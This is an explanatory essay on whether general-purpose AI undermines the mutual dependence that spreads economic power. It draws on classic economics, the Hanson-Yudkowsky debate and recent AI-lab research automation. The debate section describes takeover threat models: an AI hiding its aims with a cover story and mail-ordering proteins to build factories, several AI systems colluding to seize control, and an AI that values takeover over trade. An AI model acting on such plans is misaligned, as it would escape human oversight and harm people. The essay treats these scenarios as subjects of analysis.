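# Whether general-purpose AI erodes the specialization that spreads economic power

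## How specialization makes people depend on one another

Almost all people, firms and countries produce a few things and get the rest by trade. Economists call this the division of labor, in which different people, firms or machines do different parts of production. It raises output and also limits power, because someone who depends on thousands of strangers for food and clothing is in a poor position to dictate terms to all of them.

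General-purpose AI, meaning an AI system that can do many different kinds of task, could weaken people's dependence on one another. One argument is that a system able to do every task, or the company or government that owned it, would need no partners and so would have no reason to share power with them. A rival argument is that even a system better than people at every task would have limited time and computing power, and would gain by leaving some of the work to others. Both arguments draw on economic ideas much older than computers, and both hold only under certain conditions.

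### Why people specialize

Discussions of specialization usually start with the pin factory that Adam Smith described in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Ten men split about eighteen operations among them. One drew out the wire, another straightened it, another cut it, and so on. Together they could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 per man. Smith thought a man working alone, without training in the trade, could certainly not have made twenty pins in a day, and perhaps not even one. On those figures, the division of labor multiplied each man's output at least 240 times.

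Part of the gain from specialization comes from practice. Smith reported that a blacksmith who had never made nails could make only two or three hundred bad ones in a day, while boys who had only ever made nails could each make over 2,300. Another part comes from not having to switch tools and places, as a weaver who also farms must. The rest comes from invention, because people who attend to one operation all day tend to find a way to mechanize it. Smith credited one of the great improvements to the early steam engine to a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve. The boy tied a string to the valve so that the engine would open and shut it while he played.

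These causes all stem from the limits of human workers, who need practice to become skilled and can attend to only one thing at a time. Inborn differences contribute little. Smith wrote that a philosopher and a street porter were probably much alike for the first six or eight years of their lives, and that their later differences came mostly from their occupations.

With specialization, even a poor laborer's woolen coat takes the work of shepherds, dyers, weavers, sailors and toolmakers, most of whom he will never meet. He is always, in Smith's words, "in need of the co-operation and assistance of great multitudes", and he cannot befriend them all, so he appeals to their interest. The butcher and the baker supply his dinner because it pays them to. Relying on their interest is safer than relying on their kindness, but it works only if the laborer has something they want.

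Smith argued that the extent of the market limits specialization. A nail-maker who makes a thousand nails a day will have made 300,000 by the end of the year, but in the remote Highlands of Scotland he could not have sold even one day's output in that time. Every farmer there had to be his own butcher, baker and brewer. Such autarky, or producing everything one needs without trade, was a result of isolation, and the farmer did most of the work badly. An AI system that did everything because it was good at everything would be in a very different position.

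In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992), Becker and Murphy doubted that market size is usually what limits specialization. If it were, they reasoned, the several pin factories in England would have merged and divided the work more finely. They argued that the factories stayed separate because specialists are hard to coordinate. As a team grows, its members have more reason to shirk, more opportunity to hold out for a bigger share, and more chances to misunderstand one another. Most pediatricians do not specialize in a single childhood disease, for example, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several doctors to find out.

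They put the trade-off into a model. Producing anything requires a very large number of tasks, and *n* identical workers divide those tasks equally. In the version with specific functions, each worker's output, after coordination costs, is

$$y = A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta} - \lambda n^{\beta}$$

Here *A* stands for technology and *H* for general knowledge, with γ measuring how much that knowledge adds. The exponent θ measures how much workers gain by concentrating on fewer tasks, while λ and β set how large coordination costs are and how fast they rise with the size of the team. The best team size is the point at which the gain from one more specialist just equals the added cost of coordination:

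$$n^{*} = \left(\frac{\theta A H^{\gamma}}{\beta \lambda}\right)^{1/(\beta-\theta)}, \quad \beta > \theta > 0$$

In an invented example where the knowledge term *AH*<sup>γ</sup> is 1, θ is 0.5, β is 1 and λ is 0.05, the best team has 100 members. Each nets 5 units, compared with 0.95 for someone working alone. If θ drops to 0.1, so that concentrating on a few tasks brings little benefit, the best team shrinks to about two. If θ drops to zero, everyone does best alone. Becker and Murphy noted this limiting case, in which self-sufficiency is efficient because specialization brings no gain and coordination uses resources.

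A system that needed no practice to be good at a task would be close to that limit. But AI might also make coordination easier by drafting contracts, checking work or explaining one specialist's results to another. Halving λ in the example, with θ back at 0.5, raises the best team from 100 members to 400. The model therefore doesn't settle whether AI would increase or reduce specialization. Historically, specialists have become narrower. Becker and Murphy pointed out that at most about 15 percent of physicians specialized in the nineteenth century, while over 75 percent of American physicians did by the time they wrote. They attributed much of this kind of change to the growth of knowledge. A person who keeps learning eventually gets diminishing returns, and specialization eases that problem. Whether the trend continues depends on whether machines also face this constraint.

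### Trade between unequal producers

The pin-makers start out as equals. Trade with someone who is better at everything is harder to explain and matters more for AI. A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make that good with fewer inputs than another producer needs. Even a country with an absolute advantage in every good can gain from imports.

David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), gave an example in which this is false. His figures are the number of workers each country needs to make a certain quantity of cloth or wine in a year. He did not specify the quantities, so the usual practice is to treat each as one unit.

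| | One unit of cloth | One unit of wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 workers | 120 workers |
| Portugal | 90 workers | 80 workers |

Portugal needs fewer workers than England to make either good. If absolute advantage decided who trades, England would have nothing to sell. *An Evaluation of David Ricardo's Theory of Comparative Costs* attributes that conclusion to Smith's theory of trade.

If each country makes one unit of cloth and one of wine for itself, England uses 220 workers and Portugal 170, or 390 in total. If England instead makes both units of cloth and Portugal both units of wine, England uses 200 workers and Portugal 160, or 360 in total. Together, the two countries produce the same goods with 30 fewer workers.

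The saving comes from a difference in opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the time or resources a task takes. The labor that makes a unit of cloth could instead make 1.125 units of wine in Portugal, but only about 0.83 in England. England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning that it produces cloth at a lower opportunity cost than Portugal, even though it needs more workers to do so. Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine.

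Both sides gain as long as a unit of wine trades for between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth, but the price within that range determines how they share the gain. At one unit of cloth, England saves 20 workers and Portugal saves 10. At 0.9 units, England saves 30, because it gets its wine with the work of 90 people instead of 120. Portugal saves only one, because it trades wine that took 80 workers for cloth that it could have made with 81. So we can know that a trade benefits both sides and still know very little about how much the weaker bargainer gains.

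Portugal and England would both still gain from trade if Portugal were much further ahead. Halving both Portuguese figures, to 45 and 40, would leave Portugal's opportunity costs unchanged. A change in the ratios, however, can end the trade. If English growers learned to make a unit of wine with about 89 workers, England would still need more labor than Portugal for both goods, but the ratio of wine labor to cloth labor would be the same in both countries (89 to 100 and 80 to 90), so neither could gain by trading. Ricardo considered an English improvement in winemaking and concluded that the trade "must immediately cease", although nothing in Portugal had changed. He added that a big enough improvement might lead the two countries to swap roles. By the same reasoning, if an AI system were exactly ten times as productive as people at every task, neither it nor people would have a comparative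 advantage in anything. That is an extreme case, since AI systems are much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others.

The gain from trade in this example also depends on scarcity. Cloth has an opportunity cost in Portugal only because a worker at the loom can't also work in the vineyard. For an AI system, the scarcity would have to come from limits on computing power. Trading must also take little labor. If transporting the goods and agreeing on terms took 30 workers, they would cancel out the whole gain. Economists call the costs of finding, instructing, checking and paying a trading partner transaction costs, and these overlap heavily with the coordination costs in Becker and Murphy's model.

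English cloth-makers in Ricardo's example keep their work only because English capital and labor stay in England, a condition that later summaries tend to omit. If both could move freely, Ricardo wrote, England's capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off if Portugal made both goods. Two units of each would then take 340 workers rather than 360. He thought that investors' distrust of foreign governments and attachment to home would prevent this, and he said he would be sorry to see those feelings weaken. The corresponding worry about AI is that the land, energy and machinery that now support human work might produce more if they were controlled by whoever runs the AI.

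### From dependence to power

At a price of one for one, England would need 20 more workers to produce the same goods if the trade with Portugal stopped, and Portugal would need 10 more. Both countries depend on the trade, but England depends on it more. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a general theory of power on comparisons of this kind in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962).

Power, on his account, belongs to a relation between two parties and not to either party alone. Saying that someone "has power" is empty until we know over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

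$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}, \qquad P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Economists use the term "outside option" for what a party gets if it does not deal with the other. A good outside option lowers dependence, but only if the party can realistically take it. Emerson gave the example of an employee with other job offers, who depends less on the present employer if taking one of them would involve little travel or similar burdens.

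Emerson's main example is two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates. They enjoy playing equally and work out fair rules, such as taking turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighborhood and gets to know A but not B. B is as good a companion as before and wants to play just as much, but A now has someone else to play with. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B. The same thing would happen in the wine trade if a second country offered Portugal cloth on England's terms. Portugal could then drop England and lose almost nothing, while England would still lose 20 workers' labor if Portugal stopped trading with it.

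How useful someone is differs from how hard they are to replace. Emerson asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its center fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he suspected that scarcity was the decisive reason. A worker can do work that is essential to an employer and still have very little power if plenty of other people could do it.

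Emerson thought that an unbalanced relation tends to change, and he listed the ways it can move back toward balance. The weaker party can stop wanting what the stronger one offers, or find it somewhere else. It can offer the stronger party something new to value, such as status. Or the weaker parties can combine and deal with the stronger one as a single actor, which is how Emerson understood the organization of labor. Balance does not remove power, since two people who depend heavily on each other may each have a great deal of control over the other.

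Dependence spreads power only when it is mutual and roughly equal. Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examines what happens when countries depend on each other unequally. Suppose a large country has foreign trade worth 1,000, a small one has foreign trade worth 20, and they trade goods worth 10 with each other. That is 1 percent of the large country's trade but half of the small one's. Both countries gain from the exchange, but the large one can threaten to end it at little risk to itself, while the small one faces disaster. Hirschman's case was Germany in the 1930s, which, as American Affairs recounts, deliberately sought to dominate smaller and weaker states through trade. As these states traded more with Germany, it gained more power over them.

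States can also use trade to make themselves harder to pressure, by stockpiling goods and buying from partners they trust. Hirschman called this the supply effect, and Barry Eichengreen, writing at interest.co.nz, sees it today in efforts to make semiconductors at home and to stockpile rare earths. A country that does this improves its outside option, so it needs its partners less, even though they may need it as much as before.

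### The argument about AI

People have limited abilities, so they specialize. Specialists cannot supply all their own needs, so they depend on one another. An actor who depends on many others has to bargain with them, so economic power stays spread out. General-purpose AI could break any of these links.

The link between limited abilities and specialization is the one that general-purpose AI seems most likely to weaken. A system that can learn every task, and whose copies all have the same skills, lacks one of the main reasons people have to concentrate on a single trade. Limits on computing power might give it other reasons to specialize or trade, but those would depend on hardware and prices and could change with them.

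Katja Grace (2022) argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people owe their power largely to sharing what they learn and building on it over time, and much less to any one person's intellect. She was responding to arguments that AI is dangerous, which often start from the observation that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent. Adam Smith had made a similar point about dogs. A mastiff gets no benefit from a greyhound's speed, nor a greyhound from a mastiff's strength, because dogs cannot trade. Trade lets people bring their different talents into what he called "a common stock".

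If that is right, a system would have to match a whole economy of specialists, not just be smarter than any one of them, before it could do without them. This seems to me a good reason to expect AI systems to become superhuman at particular tasks before they become self-sufficient, but a weaker reason to think they will never become self-sufficient. An AI system can learn from the shared stock of knowledge without contributing to it, and many copies could share discoveries among themselves at least as easily as people do.

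Work can also stay specialized while separate people and companies stop depending on one another. The laborer's coat took the work of many people, each of whom had to be paid and could refuse. If one company owned a thousand AI systems, each built for a different task, the systems would rely on one another, but the company might rely on no one outside it. It could then divide the work just as finely without giving anyone else a say.

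Mutual dependence could stop producing shared power well before any AI system can do everything, because AI only has to give one side a replacement for the other. If an employer could replace a clerk with an AI system at a reasonable cost, the employer would need the clerk less, while the clerk would still need a job as much as before. The clerk's bargaining position gets worse as soon as the replacement is available, even if the employer never uses it. Organizing with other clerks may not restore it, since a strike works by withholding something the employer cannot easily get elsewhere.

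## The 2008 debate over a firm that could make everything itself

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a producer that would need almost no one else. This is a far more extreme case than an employer who replaces a clerk with software but still depends on many other people. Their argument, a series of blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), starts with an imaginary company that Hanson named UberTool.

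### Tools that improve tools

Hanson said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. These links can form a loop. For example, better design software helps engineers build faster chips, which can run better design software. When the loop is short and the links are strong, all its tools can improve together very quickly. Hanson thought these bursts of improvement usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in human history had been big enough and lasted long enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

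In Robin Hanson's thought experiment, the managers of a firm called UberTool believe they have found a set of tools that can rapidly improve one another. They might sell a few minor patents, but they would keep the main improvements for their own developers, who would use each generation of tools to build the next. They plan to wait until their costs are so low that they could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and say what would convince them that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

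If it did work, customers would need UberTool's cheap goods, but UberTool would need little from others because it could make most of what it would otherwise have to buy.

The closest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart, a computer pioneer, proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse shown in public, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood earlier than almost anyone which tools computers would make possible, and he had a skilled team using its own tools to make better ones. He never claimed this would let him take over the world, but Hanson thought anyone who believed in UberTool should have given him a decent chance of doing so.

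Engelbart's team displaced almost nothing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that the team failed for lack of a few ideas, or that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped it much. He argued that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, more than a small team can produce, and that these usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools.

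Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the world, but put more weight on the limits of what his tools could improve. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20 percent more productive, but only a tenth of the work he had in mind was struggling with the typewriter. The gain would then be 2 percent, because the software could not help the part of the brain that comes up with good sentences. Yudkowsky compared this to running a compiler, a program that translates code into a form machines can run, on its own code. The compiler might get 50 percent faster, but only once, because being faster does not make it better at finding further improvements.

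He also worked out that if a firm creates 1 percent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, making its own researchers 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent. A firm can keep trade secrets and sell only its services, as many software companies do, but that adds only a small private advantage to the progress it gets from others.

The two men agreed that a group can't leave others behind while it depends on them for its progress, but they disagreed about whether AI could let one group produce most of its own progress.

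### What keeps a winner within reach

Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The one most relevant to economic power is interdependence. When firms need inputs from one another, a winner's suppliers gain too. If a phone maker doubles its sales, the company that makes its screens will probably sell more, and may be able to charge a higher price.

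Information leaks also narrow the gap. The more competitors can learn about the leader's work, the more they can copy, which gives the leader's customers other places to buy. Hanson uses the term "niche density" for cases where each competitor can adapt to a different part of the market. A firm that would lose a direct contest may then still survive by serving buyers the winner serves badly.

UberTool's plan weakens all of these, because the firm buys little, keeps its discoveries secret and enters nearly every industry at once. But firms do not fully control how much their rivals find out. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry left much more room for latecomers. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time, partly because people had come to share more standards.

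Yudkowsky accepted the list but wanted to add what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and the accumulated advantages from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

### Why self-sufficiency is expensive

Hanson had been skeptical of self-sufficient technologies for years. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), parts of which he reposted during the debate, he argued that people who think about the future tend to expect too much independence. Human minds evolved in small tribes that supplied nearly all their own needs, so people imagine a future of space colonies or household factories that can do without the rest of the world. He wrote that such things are physically possible, but someone has to find them worth the cost. Hardly anyone wants to build a self-sufficient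 colony in Antarctica or under the sea, though either would be easier than building one in space.

One of his examples was a refrigerator-sized household factory that could build any product atom by atom from a few standard chemicals. At the time, manufacturing took about 15 percent of national income, and manufacturing machinery only about 5 percent. Precise control of atoms could make the machinery cheap. To save the rest of the cost of manufacturing, the factory would also have to plan production, check quality, deal with waste and recover from errors without human help, which would require AI far more advanced than any that existed then.

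In a post called "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson added that no general law makes production more local as technology improves. For bulk materials, a plant's throughput grows roughly with its volume, while the cost of its machinery grows with its surface area. A plant with a thousand times the throughput therefore needs machinery costing only about a hundred times as much, or about a tenth as much per unit. Small local plants save on transport and can offer more variety. The balance between large and small can shift either way. It shifted toward small when personal computers replaced shared machines, even though computing power cost more on the smaller machines.

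In his broadest argument, Hanson noted that the world economy had been doubling about every fifteen years and that innovations in each region depended on advances made in all the others. Regions isolated in the past had grown more slowly. He reasoned that for a small group to outgrow everyone else, it would need a technology whose progress depended only on the group's own advances, and progress in that technology would have to be enough to dominate all the others. "The world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description," he wrote. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but trading groups do too, and they start far ahead.

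This is a strong argument about cost, but it doesn't show that the cost will always be high. Part of Hanson's forecast also looks wrong now. He suspected that software would collectively be much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to put broad, humanlike knowledge into a single program, but companies already sell programs with very broad knowledge. Those companies still need chip makers, electricity and customers, so selling a product with general ability has not so far made them independent.

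### A producer that contains its own supply chain

In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky accepted that ordinary firms have good reasons to buy from others. Engelbart would have needed Intel's chips and an electric company's power, and matching either supplier's quality and price himself would have been very expensive. Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens once someone can afford to make such things themselves. A firm that buys its chips cannot use its own improvements to make the chips better or cheaper. If it makes them itself, each improvement can spread through more of what it does and lead to others. He saw self-sufficiency as a possible source of faster growth, while Hanson saw mostly a loss of the gains from specialization.

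His first example was an atom-level factory that could copy itself and build its own solar cells. He did not think it would necessarily give its owner control of the world. Factories might make 25 percent of their own parts, then 50, 90 and 99 percent, with other countries close behind. The owner would also need to design weapons or other means of control. He considered design the harder problem because even in computing, where people control every bit, it takes millions of programmers to get machines to do what people want.

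His second example removed that limit too. In it, one team learns to run copies of human researchers on computers at ten thousand times human speed, a day before its rivals do. In an hour, those researchers have more than a year to work on making themselves faster. If they reach a hundred thousand times human speed, the next hour gives them more than eleven years. A one-day lead, which would not matter between two car makers, could become impossible to close. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that races become less stable when competitors can do more of their own manufacturing and research. He did not expect events to follow it.

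Hanson answered that automation is different from self-sufficiency, since fully automated producers could each specialize in certain steps and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky replied that computers still did most of their work on their own general-purpose chips and rarely sent hard problems to distant specialized machines, even though they could send information almost for free. That example looks weaker now that many people send their hardest computing problems to specialized chips in distant data centers whenever they use an AI model. Hanson's distinction remains sound, but it is less reassuring than it may seem because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, several AI systems might trade improvements with one another, reach a compromise and take over together without caring about humanity at all.

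Dependence on outside suppliers might at least give people some warning. Hanson argued that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI system to build the equipment for a takeover unnoticed. Yudkowsky thought a clever enough system could invent a cover story, order proteins by mail from a laboratory, and use them to build its own tiny factories. Hanson found it hard to believe that a week-old machine could turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's put together.

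### Whether firms would choose to stay dependent

Even a producer that could do without others might prefer to trade with them. In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson argued that this depends partly on what firms expect from each other. If they all expect the winner of a technology race to take everything, they will stop sharing and treat every purchase from a rival as a weakness. He wanted companies to seek profits for their shareholders and accept depending on each other, with each expecting the others to do the same. Predictions of total victory could destroy that expectation and so cause the conflict they describe.

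Yudkowsky thought this was true only of some technologies. In some fields no one can dominate, whether or not participants share their work. In others, a leader will outgrow everyone only if it keeps its discoveries secret. Expectations matter a great deal in these fields, and he guessed that atom-level manufacturing was one of them. He put AI among technologies whose capabilities jump suddenly, where one participant may make a discovery that would let it take over, even after years of honest sharing.

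He illustrated the choice with invented numbers. An AI system that does not care about people might get 10 units of value from sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 from taking over, so it would give up a real gain from trade. The example depends on takeover being worth that much more. Hanson agreed that an AI system which saw itself in a total war would fight rather than trade. But he did not accept that AI would offer anyone such an easy victory, and said he was still waiting for an argument that AI was so different from every earlier technology.

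They also disagreed about what people should fear. In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky discussed what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. He thought a good one was possible. A world of many independent powers seemed worse to him, because each would waste enormous resources on defense and nobody could stop the cruelest from abusing the people they controlled. He therefore cared more about the goals of whoever held power than about keeping power spread out. Hanson did not rule out a good singleton, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one. He thought an AI project that announced plans to take over could provoke serious conflict even if it had no chance of succeeding.

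### AI laboratories as UberTool

Today's leading AI laboratories follow UberTool's plan only in part. They keep some models and functions back but sell access to most of their models. On September 1, 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. R&D World reports that the company gave the model's score on a test of scientific research tasks as 52.6 percent, against 22.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UberTool would have kept a research tool with that kind of lead for its own developers.

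One reason for laboratories to sell is that they need money for things they cannot make, above all chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. It adds that outside investors still provide most of the money laboratories spend. A laboratory that hid all its best work until it was ready to dominate would have to persuade investors to pay for everything in the meantime.

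A laboratory that withholds a model can still gain a head start if its own researchers use it, whether it does so to protect the public or a trade secret. How much the head start matters depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

Anthropic has published one measure of this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. (A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1 percent in March.) "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from zero (no AI involvement) to five (full autonomy). At that level, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said Claude had not reached full autonomy in any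 area it measured.

The figure comes from the company's prototype index, built from internal messages and documents. It measures who does the work, and the effect on research speed could be quite different. If AI took over 26 percent of a project's working time and finished that part instantly, and nothing else changed, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with work that people still lead, so the real effect could be larger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but probably not yet twice as fast.

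Outsiders can't easily check such estimates. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, and judged that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other problems. But METR also faulted the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. Doubts about the company's evidence are therefore not a reason to assume the effect is small.

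Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that automating one step brings only a marginal gain while people still do many of the others. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company still depends on its engineers, but now more to check code than to write it.

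### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI research could keep accelerating with no further growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. In the main loop of their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here *r* is the percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency for each 1 percent of growth in research effort. They set it at 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The term *c* is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5 using an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. The last term, *e*, is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index, and it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

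They roughly estimate *e* at 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. That makes the product about 0.6. Loosely speaking, one extra point of capability leads to about another 0.6 of a point, which leads to another 0.36, and so on until the effect dies away. Engelbart's loop died away for the same reason, though much sooner.

The margin is not very reassuring, because no one outside the laboratories knows how they divide their research spending, and the productivity estimates come largely from self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues also think *e* has been rising. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

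Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving system should either peter out or explode, since steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In the 2026 model, too, growth is steady only if the product is exactly 1. But the terms can change during research, so a loop might accelerate for a while and then stall. For example, if training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, training would become only twice as efficient even if that process eventually needed no computing power.

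A self-sustaining loop also would not necessarily satisfy Hanson's other condition, that progress in one technology be enough to dominate the rest. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI becomes extremely good at improving algorithms but not at most other economically valuable work. A laboratory with such an AI could get far ahead of its rivals in AI research and still have to buy nearly everything else.

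A laboratory could also pass the threshold without being self-sufficient even in AI, because the calculation holds the supply of researchers and computing power constant rather than setting it to zero. Chip makers would have less power over such a laboratory, since it could keep accelerating without buying more chips, but a power company could still stop it by cutting off its electricity.

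## One general AI model or many specialized ones

A laboratory that wanted to do without suppliers would need AI capable of an enormous range of work. Whether a single system could do all of it depends partly on whether AI has the same reasons to specialize as people. Someone who trains as a surgeon usually gives up the chance to become an equally good lawyer because a working life is too short for both, but an AI system may not face that limit.

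### Which human limits apply to AI

People have to learn skills individually, so a hospital that wants ten more surgeons has to wait while ten people each go through years of training. An AI developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its computers allow. Each new skill may cost extra, but the developer pays for it only once. The developer can also pool the copies' experience. K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave the example of self-driving cars, whose developer can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. Smith's nail-making boys were faster than the blacksmith because they had more practice, but practice gives specialists little protection against a competitor that can copy a skill once it has been learned.

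Human know-how is also hard to pass on, whereas some AI skills are files. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "skills" that developers can load, combine and swap without retraining a model. Some are written instructions with a fixed format for the answer, and others also look things up in a collection of documents. In the book's example of a system that alerts caregivers, developers can move the medical adviser to a different field of medicine by replacing its list of medical facts.

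Current AI systems don't learn much on the job. Seb Krier, who leads work on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, named continual learning as one of the abilities still missing, speaking for himself on the podcast Justified Posteriors in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people.) A new employee is not very useful on the first day but becomes more valuable by picking things up.

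AI models also have a rough equivalent of limited working memory, the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. A copy that has filled its context window with a hospital's patient records has no room for a law firm's case files. Programmers can partly get around this limit with a scaffold, the software that controls what a model reads and which tools it can use. *Language Models will be Scaffolds* describes a proposal from late 2025, Recursive Language Models, for a scaffold that would let a model handle almost unlimited input on any task. But reading everything still takes computing power, so a company has reason not to make every copy read every file.

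The cost of running a model may be the most lasting reason to specialize. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that using a very general model for every narrow task would be extremely expensive, so companies will compress general models into smaller ones for particular uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model costs $1 per insurance claim and gets 1 percent of claims wrong, while a small specialized model costs 5 cents and gets 10 percent wrong. The specialized model saves 95 cents per claim but makes nine more mistakes per hundred claims, so it is the better choice as long as each mistake costs less than about $10.56.

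If the general model's price fell to 10 cents, that limit would drop to about 56 cents, and the specialist would lose most of its work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Krier co-wrote, argues that custom models may be slightly cheaper even then. That is probably true of simple tasks that come up very often, but saving a few cents won't matter to someone who needs a contract to be right.

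### The case for many services

Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. Together they could do whatever people want from a general AI, although no single system would do it all. He was arguing against a common picture of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person or human organization) as a single agent with its own goals.

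He thought the nature of the work favors specialization, regardless of human limits. His examples were organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Little of what a chemist learns helps an accountant, so the two can study at the same time. Little of what happens in the laboratory on a given day matters to the people answering customers. Merging these daily tasks would bring almost no benefit, even for a system that could remember and communicate far more than a person. Coordinating them is another job, which needs mostly different knowledge.

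Even a single neural network can contain specialized parts. Drexler described a translation system in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. These networks all had the same design, but during training they came to specialize in different features of grammar and meaning.

Some of his case now looks dated. In 2019 a network that recognized faces could not translate French, and he found it hard to imagine what a single system that generalized across all human knowledge would be. Companies now sell single models that translate, interpret pictures and write code. His point about the structure of work still holds, but it applies to the parts within one system as well as to a market of many systems.

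Krier's version of the argument allows for very general models. In a tweet quoted by *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay that disputes his argument, he wrote that most of AI's value will come from products, which adapt the raw cognitive power of models to particular users' needs. He added that people overrate individual intelligence, since most innovations come from cooperation and market competition.

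In the Justified Posteriors interview, Krier connected this to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge is local and that no central planner can collect it. Krier doubted that one giant model could guess everything a business knows about its circumstances. He saw a division of labor between the model and the software that links it to a company's private data, permissions, legal duties and customers. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, objected that most people who use AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) seem content with one of two scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Krier answered that most legal departments probably don't use either, and that both call on many outside tools. He said he was far from sure of his view.

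Fradkin's objection matters for economic power because those two scaffolds come from companies that also make the models. If most users are content with them, much of the division of labor will take place inside two companies, even if Krier is right about it.

### The case for one mind

*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that markets are a workaround for minds that can't merge. People can't share the contents of their minds directly. They learn slowly, lose much of what they know in passing it on, and can't work on law and medicine at the same time. Prices, contracts and property rights let them work together despite these limits. On this view, economists have mistaken a response to human limits for a fact about intelligence.

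The essay imagines an AI that masters contract law and then sends the relevant weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned, to other AIs, which gain years of experience in milliseconds. A system that could see everything its parts knew and share all its resources among them would not need prices to coordinate them. The essay also treats making good products as a skill that a general AI could learn. If so, the company that owns the model could have it design the products too, and Krier's independent product makers would have little left to sell.

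The essay argues that specialized AI models won't keep a lead over general ones. It cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that methods which use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise about a particular problem. A specialized medical or legal model may beat the general ones, but the essay predicts that within a few months the next general model will catch up and also be better at everything else. It offers no test results showing how often this happens.

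Some readers who replied to the essay thought merging would be harder than it sounds. If copies of a model keep learning by changing their own weights, they drift apart, and a skill taken from one may not work in another. If one copy spends a year in a hospital and another spends it in a law firm, the developer can clone either one but can't combine their experience in a single copy. The copies could send each other text instead, but only as much as fits in the receiver's context window. Putting everything into the weights risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Another reader compared the problem to software, where anyone can copy useful code, but integrating it is expensive and may introduce security risks.

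One commenter argued that even an excellent model does nothing useful until someone gives it the context of a specific job, which in effect makes it a specialist. The essay's author replied that this context is small, because people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years and spend part of that time learning general professional skills that the AI would already have. The author thought a summary of the remaining job-specific knowledge would usually be enough.

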